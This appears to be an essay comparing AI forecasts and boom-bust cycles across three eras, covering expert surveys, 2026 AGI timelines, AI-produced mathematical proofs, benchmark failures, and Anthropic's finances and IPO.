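The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI, however, counts Vinge's prediction as wrong because the thirty years given in his abstract ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence. It ignores his statement in the essay that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

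### What would count as human-level AI

Vague terms make these forecasts harder to judge than vague dates do. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A forecaster who meant "as good as people at the hardest intellectual work" could claim success today, but one who meant "as good as people at everything" could not.

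Even the Turing test, which sounds precise, depends on who the judge is and how long the test lasts. It is much easier to fool an ordinary person for five minutes than an expert for several hours. A machine that passed might still be unable to do anybody's job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Expert surveys have often asked about machines that outperform people at every task. Machines could easily meet the first definition decades before the second. A machine that could do all office work but no plumbing might count as AGI under the RAND study's definition, depending on how work is counted, but it would not meet the stricter one.

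### Expert surveys since 2005

Surveys can include people who would never have published a forecast. Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on human-level AI between the 1972 poll and one in 2005. Müller and Bostrom summarise several later surveys and describe their own.

| Year | Answers | Milestone | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 123 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
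| 2009 | 21 | Machines pass the Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | 170 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| 2022 | – | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 24 |

(From 2009 on, the median is the year by which the typical respondent gave the milestone an even chance.)

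The 2006 answers came from a conference at Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said that machines would need more than fifty years and another 50 said "never", which contradicts the idea that AI researchers always expect success in twenty years.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50 per cent date depends a lot on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 were people at conferences on AGI, most of whom were committed to building it, and their median for a 50 per cent chance was 2040. The median was 2048 among philosophers and theorists, and 2050 among both Greek AI researchers and the most-cited authors in AI. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited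 authors and about a tenth of the Greek researchers replied.

The 10 per cent date, 2022, has passed without human-level AI, but anyone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance should expect it not to happen. In a more revealing question, respondents could pick any number of approaches that might contribute most, and 48 per cent picked cognitive science while only 40 per cent picked neural networks. Most respondents therefore left out the method behind every leading AI system of the 2020s, in about the year it won the image-recognition contest.

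Respondents also doubted that there would be a sudden intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years. The most-cited authors put these chances at 5 and 50 per cent.

The research group AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* reports that 2,778 people responded to the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median forecast for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

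These medians are less exact than they look. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and that analysts then fit a curve to each set of answers and combine the curves. Suppose a respondent gives a 10 per cent chance by 2035, 30 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2100. Analysts have to infer the even-odds year, which the respondent didn't give. A straight line between the last two points puts it at 2083, but a curve that rises quickly and then flattens would put it decades earlier.

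The respondents also contradicted each other, or themselves. If machines outperform people at every task in 2047, it is odd that they would not take over every job until 2116. Sarma and colleagues reply that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for that. They add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it changed between 2022 and 2023. That change probably still reflects a shift in opinion, because both rounds asked about the same milestones.

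Surveyed experts expected human-level AI to take longer than the 16 to 25 years that published forecasters favoured, except in 2023. This fits the suspicion that optimists are more likely to publish.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI solved a major open problem in less than two years, rather than the thirty the researchers had expected.

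Late in 2025, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave 81 per cent and the most pessimistic quarter 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about one chance in ten each year for the optimists and one in forty for the pessimists. One early success can't refute either estimate, but it is much more likely if the optimists were right. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave AI only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

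Forecasters also underestimated progress on tests that AI companies were already working on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Todd puts the actual score at 53 per cent by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, he had forecast 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026.

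Todd found that superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, were among the worst at forecasting AI progress, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still underestimated the pace. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and events they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. This is a better record than their reputation suggests, but Todd covers only 18 months, and progress sped up in that period, which would have made any optimist's forecasts look good.

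He blames two errors for his own misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When progress is exponential, the same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2 to 4 per cent also doubles a score from 10 to 20, but he had been expecting a rise from 10 to about 12. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

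Forecasts made in spring 2026 were again too low. METR measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. Todd says AI reached three hours in April, the month the survey opened. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

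But AI can do well in tests without doing as well at work. Naam argues that test designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. By his figures, the gap between forecasts that extend METR's trend and real research at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, including Todd, have been right. Whether people overestimate AI therefore depends on whether the measure is test scores, research or the economy.

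### The forecasts of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, was "updating nearer and nearer" and expected AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). On November 10 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published even bolder dates for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

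| Forecaster | Milestone | What it means | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | A machine can do the mental tasks that people typically can | 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | A machine has the full range of human mental abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
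| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

Legg's forecast is for a machine that matches ordinary people. Lifland and colleagues give a similar chance of a machine that beats the best experts by the same deadline, so their forecast is much more aggressive. Outsiders will find it hard to recognise a Superhuman AI Researcher, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to prove that it has one.

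Lifland and colleagues admit that their earlier model forecast progress that was too slow. After METR reported on Anthropic, they calculated that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which forecast the fastest progress, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent. They then extended several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does and its staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The resulting dates ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, which withheld the most important evidence.

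Kokotajlo's own dates have moved later and then earlier. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was his most likely single year, while his median, the year by which he saw an even chance, was already 2028. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo then said "around 2030". In August 2026 he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and in November he moved to 2027.

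News reports can make changes in forecasts look larger than they are. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 with a revised date of 2034. But 2027 was the most likely year and 2034 was the median. The median is usually later than the most likely year in such forecasts, because superintelligence could arrive decades late but only a year or two early.

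Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting, and asks why those people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Most people who worry about such risks think in terms of a few years.

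### Optimism or low skill

Every date for human-level AI that has expired was too early, but this alone doesn't show that forecasters are biased towards optimism, because nobody can prove that a date was too late until such AI exists. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035, and forecasters have spread their dates evenly from 2015 to 2055, so that they are right on average. By now, more than a quarter of their forecasts would have failed, all by being too early, even though the forecasters had no bias.

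Milestones that AI has already reached are a fairer test, because forecasters could have missed them in either direction. Herbert Simon expected a computer chess champion in ten years, and it took forty. In 2024, the researchers expected a major mathematical proof to take thirty years, until 2054, and it took less than two. These are only two cases, remembered because the errors were so large, but AI also passed many other tests earlier than forecast in 2025 and 2026. Because forecasters have erred in both directions, adding years to their dates is not a reliable correction, and it would have made the 2054 forecast worse.

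The founders were too optimistic, and so was Good. The record as a whole fits low skill better than a constant bias. Forecasters seem to react to recent events. The surveyed researchers moved their date by 13 years in one year, and Kokotajlo moved his by about two years one way and then three the other. Reliable forecasters are also hard to identify. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

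Todd's improvement suggests that forecasters can learn when they get quick answers, as they now do every few months for test scores. They have no such practice with human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala advised being much less certain about any date. The record gives readers good reason to doubt that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, but it doesn't support confidence that it will take until 2047 either.

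## The wave of the 2020s compared with the earlier two

Several of the industry's best-known leaders believe the singularity has already begun, so they no longer give a date for it. Kahn (2026) collected their statements in *Welcome to the singularity* for *Fortune*. In August, the founders of the payment company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had started that year. Demis Hassabis was a little more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

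On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived, and added "Welcome to the singularity". El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk did not say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered within hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces his post. LeCun pointed out that nobody has built a level-5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, even though car companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training,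 and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

Musk's claim was too strong, because one proof, even of the most famous open problem in mathematics, can't show that a machine far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. It is harder to judge whether the singularity has begun, because people mean different things by it. The Stripe founders themselves called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Clark used it for the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. This may already be true in pure mathematics, since mathematicians will need months or years to work through the proofs that OpenAI published in October. But Vinge predicted a break in history, and most of life in December 2026 is still about as foreseeable as it was.

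In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) makes a better case than Musk did. He argues that AI now produces new knowledge, that people use some of it to build better AI, and that "singularity" always referred to this loop. The mathematics is strong evidence that AI produces new knowledge, but a proof about prime numbers does not help anyone train a model. The claim that people use such knowledge to build better AI depends on the companies' own research figures, which show clear acceleration only at Anthropic.

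Most of the people who announce the singularity profit when investors believe them. LeCun has an opposing interest. He is working at AMI Labs on an alternative to today's language models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026).

### Haigh's table of two eras

Thomas Haigh's early 2025 column in Communications of the ACM includes a table comparing twentieth-century AI with twenty-first-century AI. Four of its twelve rows list similarities. In both eras, AI attracted enormous hype, required the fastest computers, was a name for an arbitrary collection of technologies, and had only a loose connection to how people think. The other eight rows list differences. AI moved from mostly academic work that relied on government money to mostly commercial work that relies on investors' money, and from symbols and rules written by people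 to networks that train themselves from data.

The table treats everything before 2000 as one era, in which people rarely used AI outside a laboratory. That description fits the 1960s much better than the 1980s, when DEC relied on XCON in its factories and companies bought hundreds of expert systems. Commercial use therefore separates the 2020s from the first wave but not from the second.

Haigh also classes symbolic methods as old and neural networks as new, but the Riemann proof used both. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Claude is fuzzy and statistical, while the proof checker in Lean, the language Alpöge used, is "an older style of computation" that applies exact rules literally. A neural network can guess what to try next, but it takes a rule-based checker, which can't make such guesses, to guarantee that they are right.

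The last row covers the critics. Haigh says earlier critics called AI empty hype and today's call it all-powerful and biased, but many people still call it empty hype. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes sceptics who kept sharing a physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw in the Riemann proof, even after Lean's maintainers had certified the proof.

### From demonstrations to open problems

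The programs of the 1960s proved textbook theorems and moved simulated blocks but failed on larger problems. As a student in the early 1990s, Haigh noticed that AI differed from the rest of computer science. The database query techniques he learned were small versions of methods that worked on real problems, but the search techniques from his AI classes would have failed on them.

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether today's methods are any better. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which the organisers already know the answers. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, although the first-step fallacy had given good reason to doubt that open problems would soon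 follow. Claude's progress took months on the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain values, called zeros, all lie on one line. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a decades-old bound on how many of them do but had not proved the rest, and the full proof came three months later.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Mentions measure a problem's fame better than its difficulty, but mathematicians had made these problems famous long before any AI company tried them. The researchers at the 1954 translation demonstration, by contrast, picked their own 49 sentences.

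Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks it is no longer plausible that companies solved only the famous problems that happened to suit their models. For thirty years, he says, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Even so, few people saw the proof coming. Noahpinion reports in *AI biosecurity* that the mathematician Terence Tao had said only weeks earlier that AI would probably need until 2050.

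OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a rough idea of how often AI fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of these and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The full solutions number about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the company has not revealed which problems the model failed to solve. Solving 6 per cent of the famous problems they tried would be extraordinary for a human mathematician, but a list of the model's failures would tell outsiders more about its limits than the list of successes does.

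Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of work by a model that anyone can rent. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, 4,000 attempts at $1,000 each come to $4 million, or about $17,000 for each complete solution. No computer could find a long proof this cheaply by trying every sequence of steps, so the model must be very good at picking promising sequences. It learned to do this from examples, whereas programmers in the 1960s tried to write rules for it and failed, which is why they could not overcome the combinatorial explosion.

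Only 21 per cent of the October results are counterexamples, so the model did more than look for exceptions. Haigh had doubted that a program that predicts the next word could produce new ideas. Mathematicians who recognised parts of the proofs disagree with him, with qualifications. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick from his own papers, in which he replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", where nobody had thought of using it.

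Alpöge gives Claude more credit than that. He had found a way to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument needed a chain of constructions, and Claude suggested making the chain √X long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

Both companies also use mathematics to advertise, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes. It took Dreyfus to expose an overpraised geometry proof in the 1960s, whereas outsiders can now check such claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities needed a day to confirm that Lean's library states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code run without errors and prove exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept every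 step.

But this also makes mathematics an unusually favourable case. Haigh points out that DeepMind could train a program on old Atari games because a game keeps its own score. Lean similarly checks a proof automatically. In physics or biology somebody has to run an experiment, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will make less difference the more a subject depends on experiments. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas in the papers.

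Evidence from outside mathematics is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at reports of security flaws in software. AI found most of the extra flaws reported in 2026 for cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on. For Firefox and Microsoft's products, AI was credited with only a small share of the rise. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used also grew much more slowly than the number found. The tools do find flaws in real software, but many of those flaws may not matter much.

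### Mistakes on easy questions

Expert systems were brittle, and Haigh thought chatbots were too. He tested ChatGPT with the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. One of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises the player's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. ChatGPT explained this perfectly. Haigh then tried six versions, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped. In one the host revealed the car, and in another the player wanted a goat. ChatGPT advised switching every time, and Haigh concluded that it was "just faking it".

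He was probably right about the chatbot he tested, but his result is now out of date. The nearest current equivalent is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of 18 models. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and most people would find them easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

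Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five slightly older models had already got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. The drop in scores is also less alarming than it looks. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time. But it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting 50 steps in a row right, so it would be unreliable on long jobs unless something caught its mistakes along the way.

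Language models give inconsistent answers, a different weakness from the brittleness of 1980s expert systems. An expert system that lacked a rule about corroded cables gave the same bad advice every time, and its owner could find the gap and add the rule. A language model may answer a question correctly three times and wrongly the fourth. Users can catch many such errors by asking again and comparing the answers, which would have been useless with an expert system. But nobody can fix the errors by editing a rule, because the network doesn't contain a separate rule that produces them.

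Automatic checking also helps to explain how the same models can prove the Riemann hypothesis and miscount mugs. Lean would have rejected the proof if any step in its 17 million lines had been false, so Claude could make any number of mistakes and try again. Mistakes remain in work where nothing checks each step.

Vision is the main exception to the pattern of occasional slips. It accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the Google study, and giving models more time to reason helped far less than it did with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found similar trouble when it let models work in many steps, as agents. On 387 tasks, this reduced the cases in which they misidentified an object, a person or a role from 181 to 147, but the cases in which they mistook things that overlap in a flat picture for things lined up in space only fell from 102 to 101. In one example, GPT-6 Astra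 failed to spot the one man in a group who was looking in a different direction from the rest. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which collected 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

### Driverless cars and robots

Both of LeCun's examples depend on seeing and acting in the physical world. Driverless cars were also one of the broken promises of the 1980s, when DARPA gave up on its land vehicle. In early 2025, Haigh still called truly autonomous cars "elusive" despite huge investment.

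That was only half true. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Engineers call this level 4, because the cars drive themselves only in areas and conditions for which the company has prepared them. One person who replied to LeCun said that superhuman self-driving cars were already taking customers and that the label "level 5" was irrelevant. This is right for someone who wants a ride across San Francisco. But a level 5 car would also have to drive everywhere else, and SHRDLU too failed outside the world prepared for it. The important change since SHRDLU is that the prepared world has grown from a few simulated blocks to entire cities.

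Another reply was that a 17-year-old learner has already had 17 years of training. This weakens LeCun's comparison less than it seems to. A billion hours of driving data is 50 million times as much as 20 hours of lessons. Seventeen years of waking life come to about 100,000 hours, so even if all of them count as practice, the car company still has 10,000 times as much. The rest of people's advantage may come from evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to improve eyes and limbs but very little time to improve the ability to do algebra. Moravec made this argument in the 1980s to explain why computers could do adult reasoning more easily than they could match the skills of a small child.

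Herbert Simon also expected hands and eyes to be harder to replace than thinking, so clumsy robots shouldn't surprise either side of the argument. They don't rule out human-level AI, which usually refers to intellectual work, but they matter for an intelligence explosion because one of its slow steps is building chip factories and power stations.

Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, takes a position between LeCun and Musk. He said in May that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His claim about those limits stopped being true about four months later.

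### Who pays, and what they get

Government agencies funded the first wave, and governments and companies funded the second. Investors and customers are funding the third, with far larger sums. The whole AI industry of 1988 was worth a few billion dollars. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

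Customers don't spend that much on a demonstration, so this is good evidence that the product is useful, though weaker evidence of a good business. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that lenders can exchange for shares. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

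Relational databases outlasted expert systems because their makers could solve the hard part once for every customer. Language models share this advantage, since a company trains one model and millions of people use it for translation, tax questions and programming without writing any rules. Haigh notes that programmers could add machine learning to their own products with only a vague idea of what the algorithms did. But a database company could make another copy of its program at almost no cost, whereas every answer from a language model costs money to compute. Rivals also soon make each model obsolete.

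The effects on the wider economy are still small. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of rising share prices. This increase comes from spending on AI, so it would appear even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Higher productivity would show that AI is helping people to produce more, but Furman calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

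Stripe sees more change in its own data. From January, the number of companies that people set up through its service more than doubled, and the typical new customer earned 50 per cent more than new customers had a year earlier. The Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20 per cent more new one-person firms than in 2025, while the number of larger ones barely changed. But Stripe attracts the sort of technology business that would adopt AI first, and some people start one-person firms because they can't find a job.

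Investors had become nervous by the autumn. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell by more than 11 per cent between early October and 19 November. Chip companies lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Anthropic first sold shares to the public during this decline. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that buyers' estimates of the company's fair value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 and $1.3 trillion in November. OpenAI published its 372 results in the same period, so the technology was advancing quickly while share prices fell. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion.

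Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investors as sales. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These companies make chips or rent out computing. When a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, sales look healthier than they would from outside demand alone. If the customer then fails, the supplier loses both the investment and the sales.

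*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warned buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Haigh borrows the word "critihype" for warnings like this, because telling people that a product may end the world also tells them how powerful it is. In a prospectus, there is also a more ordinary explanation, which is that companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one.

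### What a crash would and would not prove

If AI shares and funding collapsed, the 2020s would repeat the 1980s financially, and people would call it a third AI winter. The collapse would show that investors had expected too much profit. It would not disprove the singularity prediction, which is about what machines will be able to do, though many people would conclude that the singularity had been hype all along. The makers of Lisp machines went bankrupt while their customers kept the same capabilities by running the same programs on cheaper computers.

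Investors can lose money even when they are right about the technology. Haigh gives the example of American railways, which transformed the country in the late nineteenth century. European investors paid for far too many, and in the 1880s J. P. Morgan bought up the struggling companies cheaply. Cisco, which makes network equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000 because investors expected the internet to grow. The internet did grow, and Cisco's sales and profits are now higher than they were then, but by early 2025 it was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies.

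Competition is the usual reason. To earn its investors 5 per cent a year on a value of $1.3 trillion, Anthropic would need annual profits of $65 billion, which is only possible if customers can't get something similar for less. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in December the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best commercial one. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again. If this continues, users will get most of the benefit of AI and shareholders very little, however clever the models become.

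A technology can also work and still not spread. A column in Prospect gives the example of the Segway, a self-balancing, two-wheeled electric scooter. Steve Jobs predicted that it would be as important as the personal computer. It worked exactly as its inventor intended, but it couldn't climb stairs and many people found it frightening, so today it mostly carries tourists and airport police. The column includes a warning about the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle", a graph on which each new technology rises to a peak of excitement, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers. Many technologies never recover, although the graph can easily give the impression that they all do. The graph is also a poor guide to timing. In 2024 Gartner placed generative AI on its way into the trough, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold the following year.

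A crash could still delay the singularity without refuting the prediction. Expert systems ran on ordinary computers, so researchers without funding could go on improving them. Today's leading models need enormous amounts of computing, and investors pay for much of it. The data centres would remain after a crash, as the railways did, and new owners could buy them cheaply. But the AI chips in them would become outdated within a few years, whereas a railway line lasts for decades.

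### Japan then, China now

The American and British governments spent heavily on AI in the 1980s because they feared Japan, but Japan's fifth-generation project was only a plan and missed its main goals, whereas China's models already exist. The best downloadable model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one trailed it by about three months. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

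China's strength as a rival depends partly on how its companies caught up. In September, American security agencies accused six of them of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies call it one factor among several. A company that learns mainly from its rival's answers can stay close behind but will find it hard to take the lead. The Japanese engineers of the 1980s instead tried to leap ahead with their own design, which ordinary workstations overtook.

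Rivalry between countries affects the speed of AI research much more than its chances of success. Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan brought in hundreds of millions of dollars but did not make expert systems less brittle. Competition with China could likewise sustain funding after private investors lose patience, because a government that fears falling behind has reasons to spend besides profit. That would make a third AI winter less likely than the experience of the 1980s suggests, though it would not make forecasts of human-level AI more accurate.

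| | 1956 to the early 1970s | The 1980s | The 2020s, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Search, guided by hand-written rules | Rules taken from specialists | Neural networks that learn from data, sometimes with a rule-based checker |
| What enthusiasts promised | Human-level AI within 10 to 20 years | Mostly programs for one specialist's job | Superintelligence within a few years, or already here |
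| Success outside demonstrations | Rare | In narrow jobs such as XCON's | In open mathematical problems and programming, less so in the physical world |
| Typical failure | The search grows too large | The same absurd answer whenever a rule is missing | Occasional slips on easy questions, especially about pictures |
| Work needed for each new use | A new program | New interviews and new rules | Often only a request in plain English |
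| Main source of money | Government agencies | Companies and governments | Investors and customers |
| Rival abroad | The Soviet Union, chiefly in machine translation | Japan, which had a plan | China, which has competitive models |
| What happened to the money | Deep cuts in some places while interest grew | An AI winter | Shares fell in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue kept growing |
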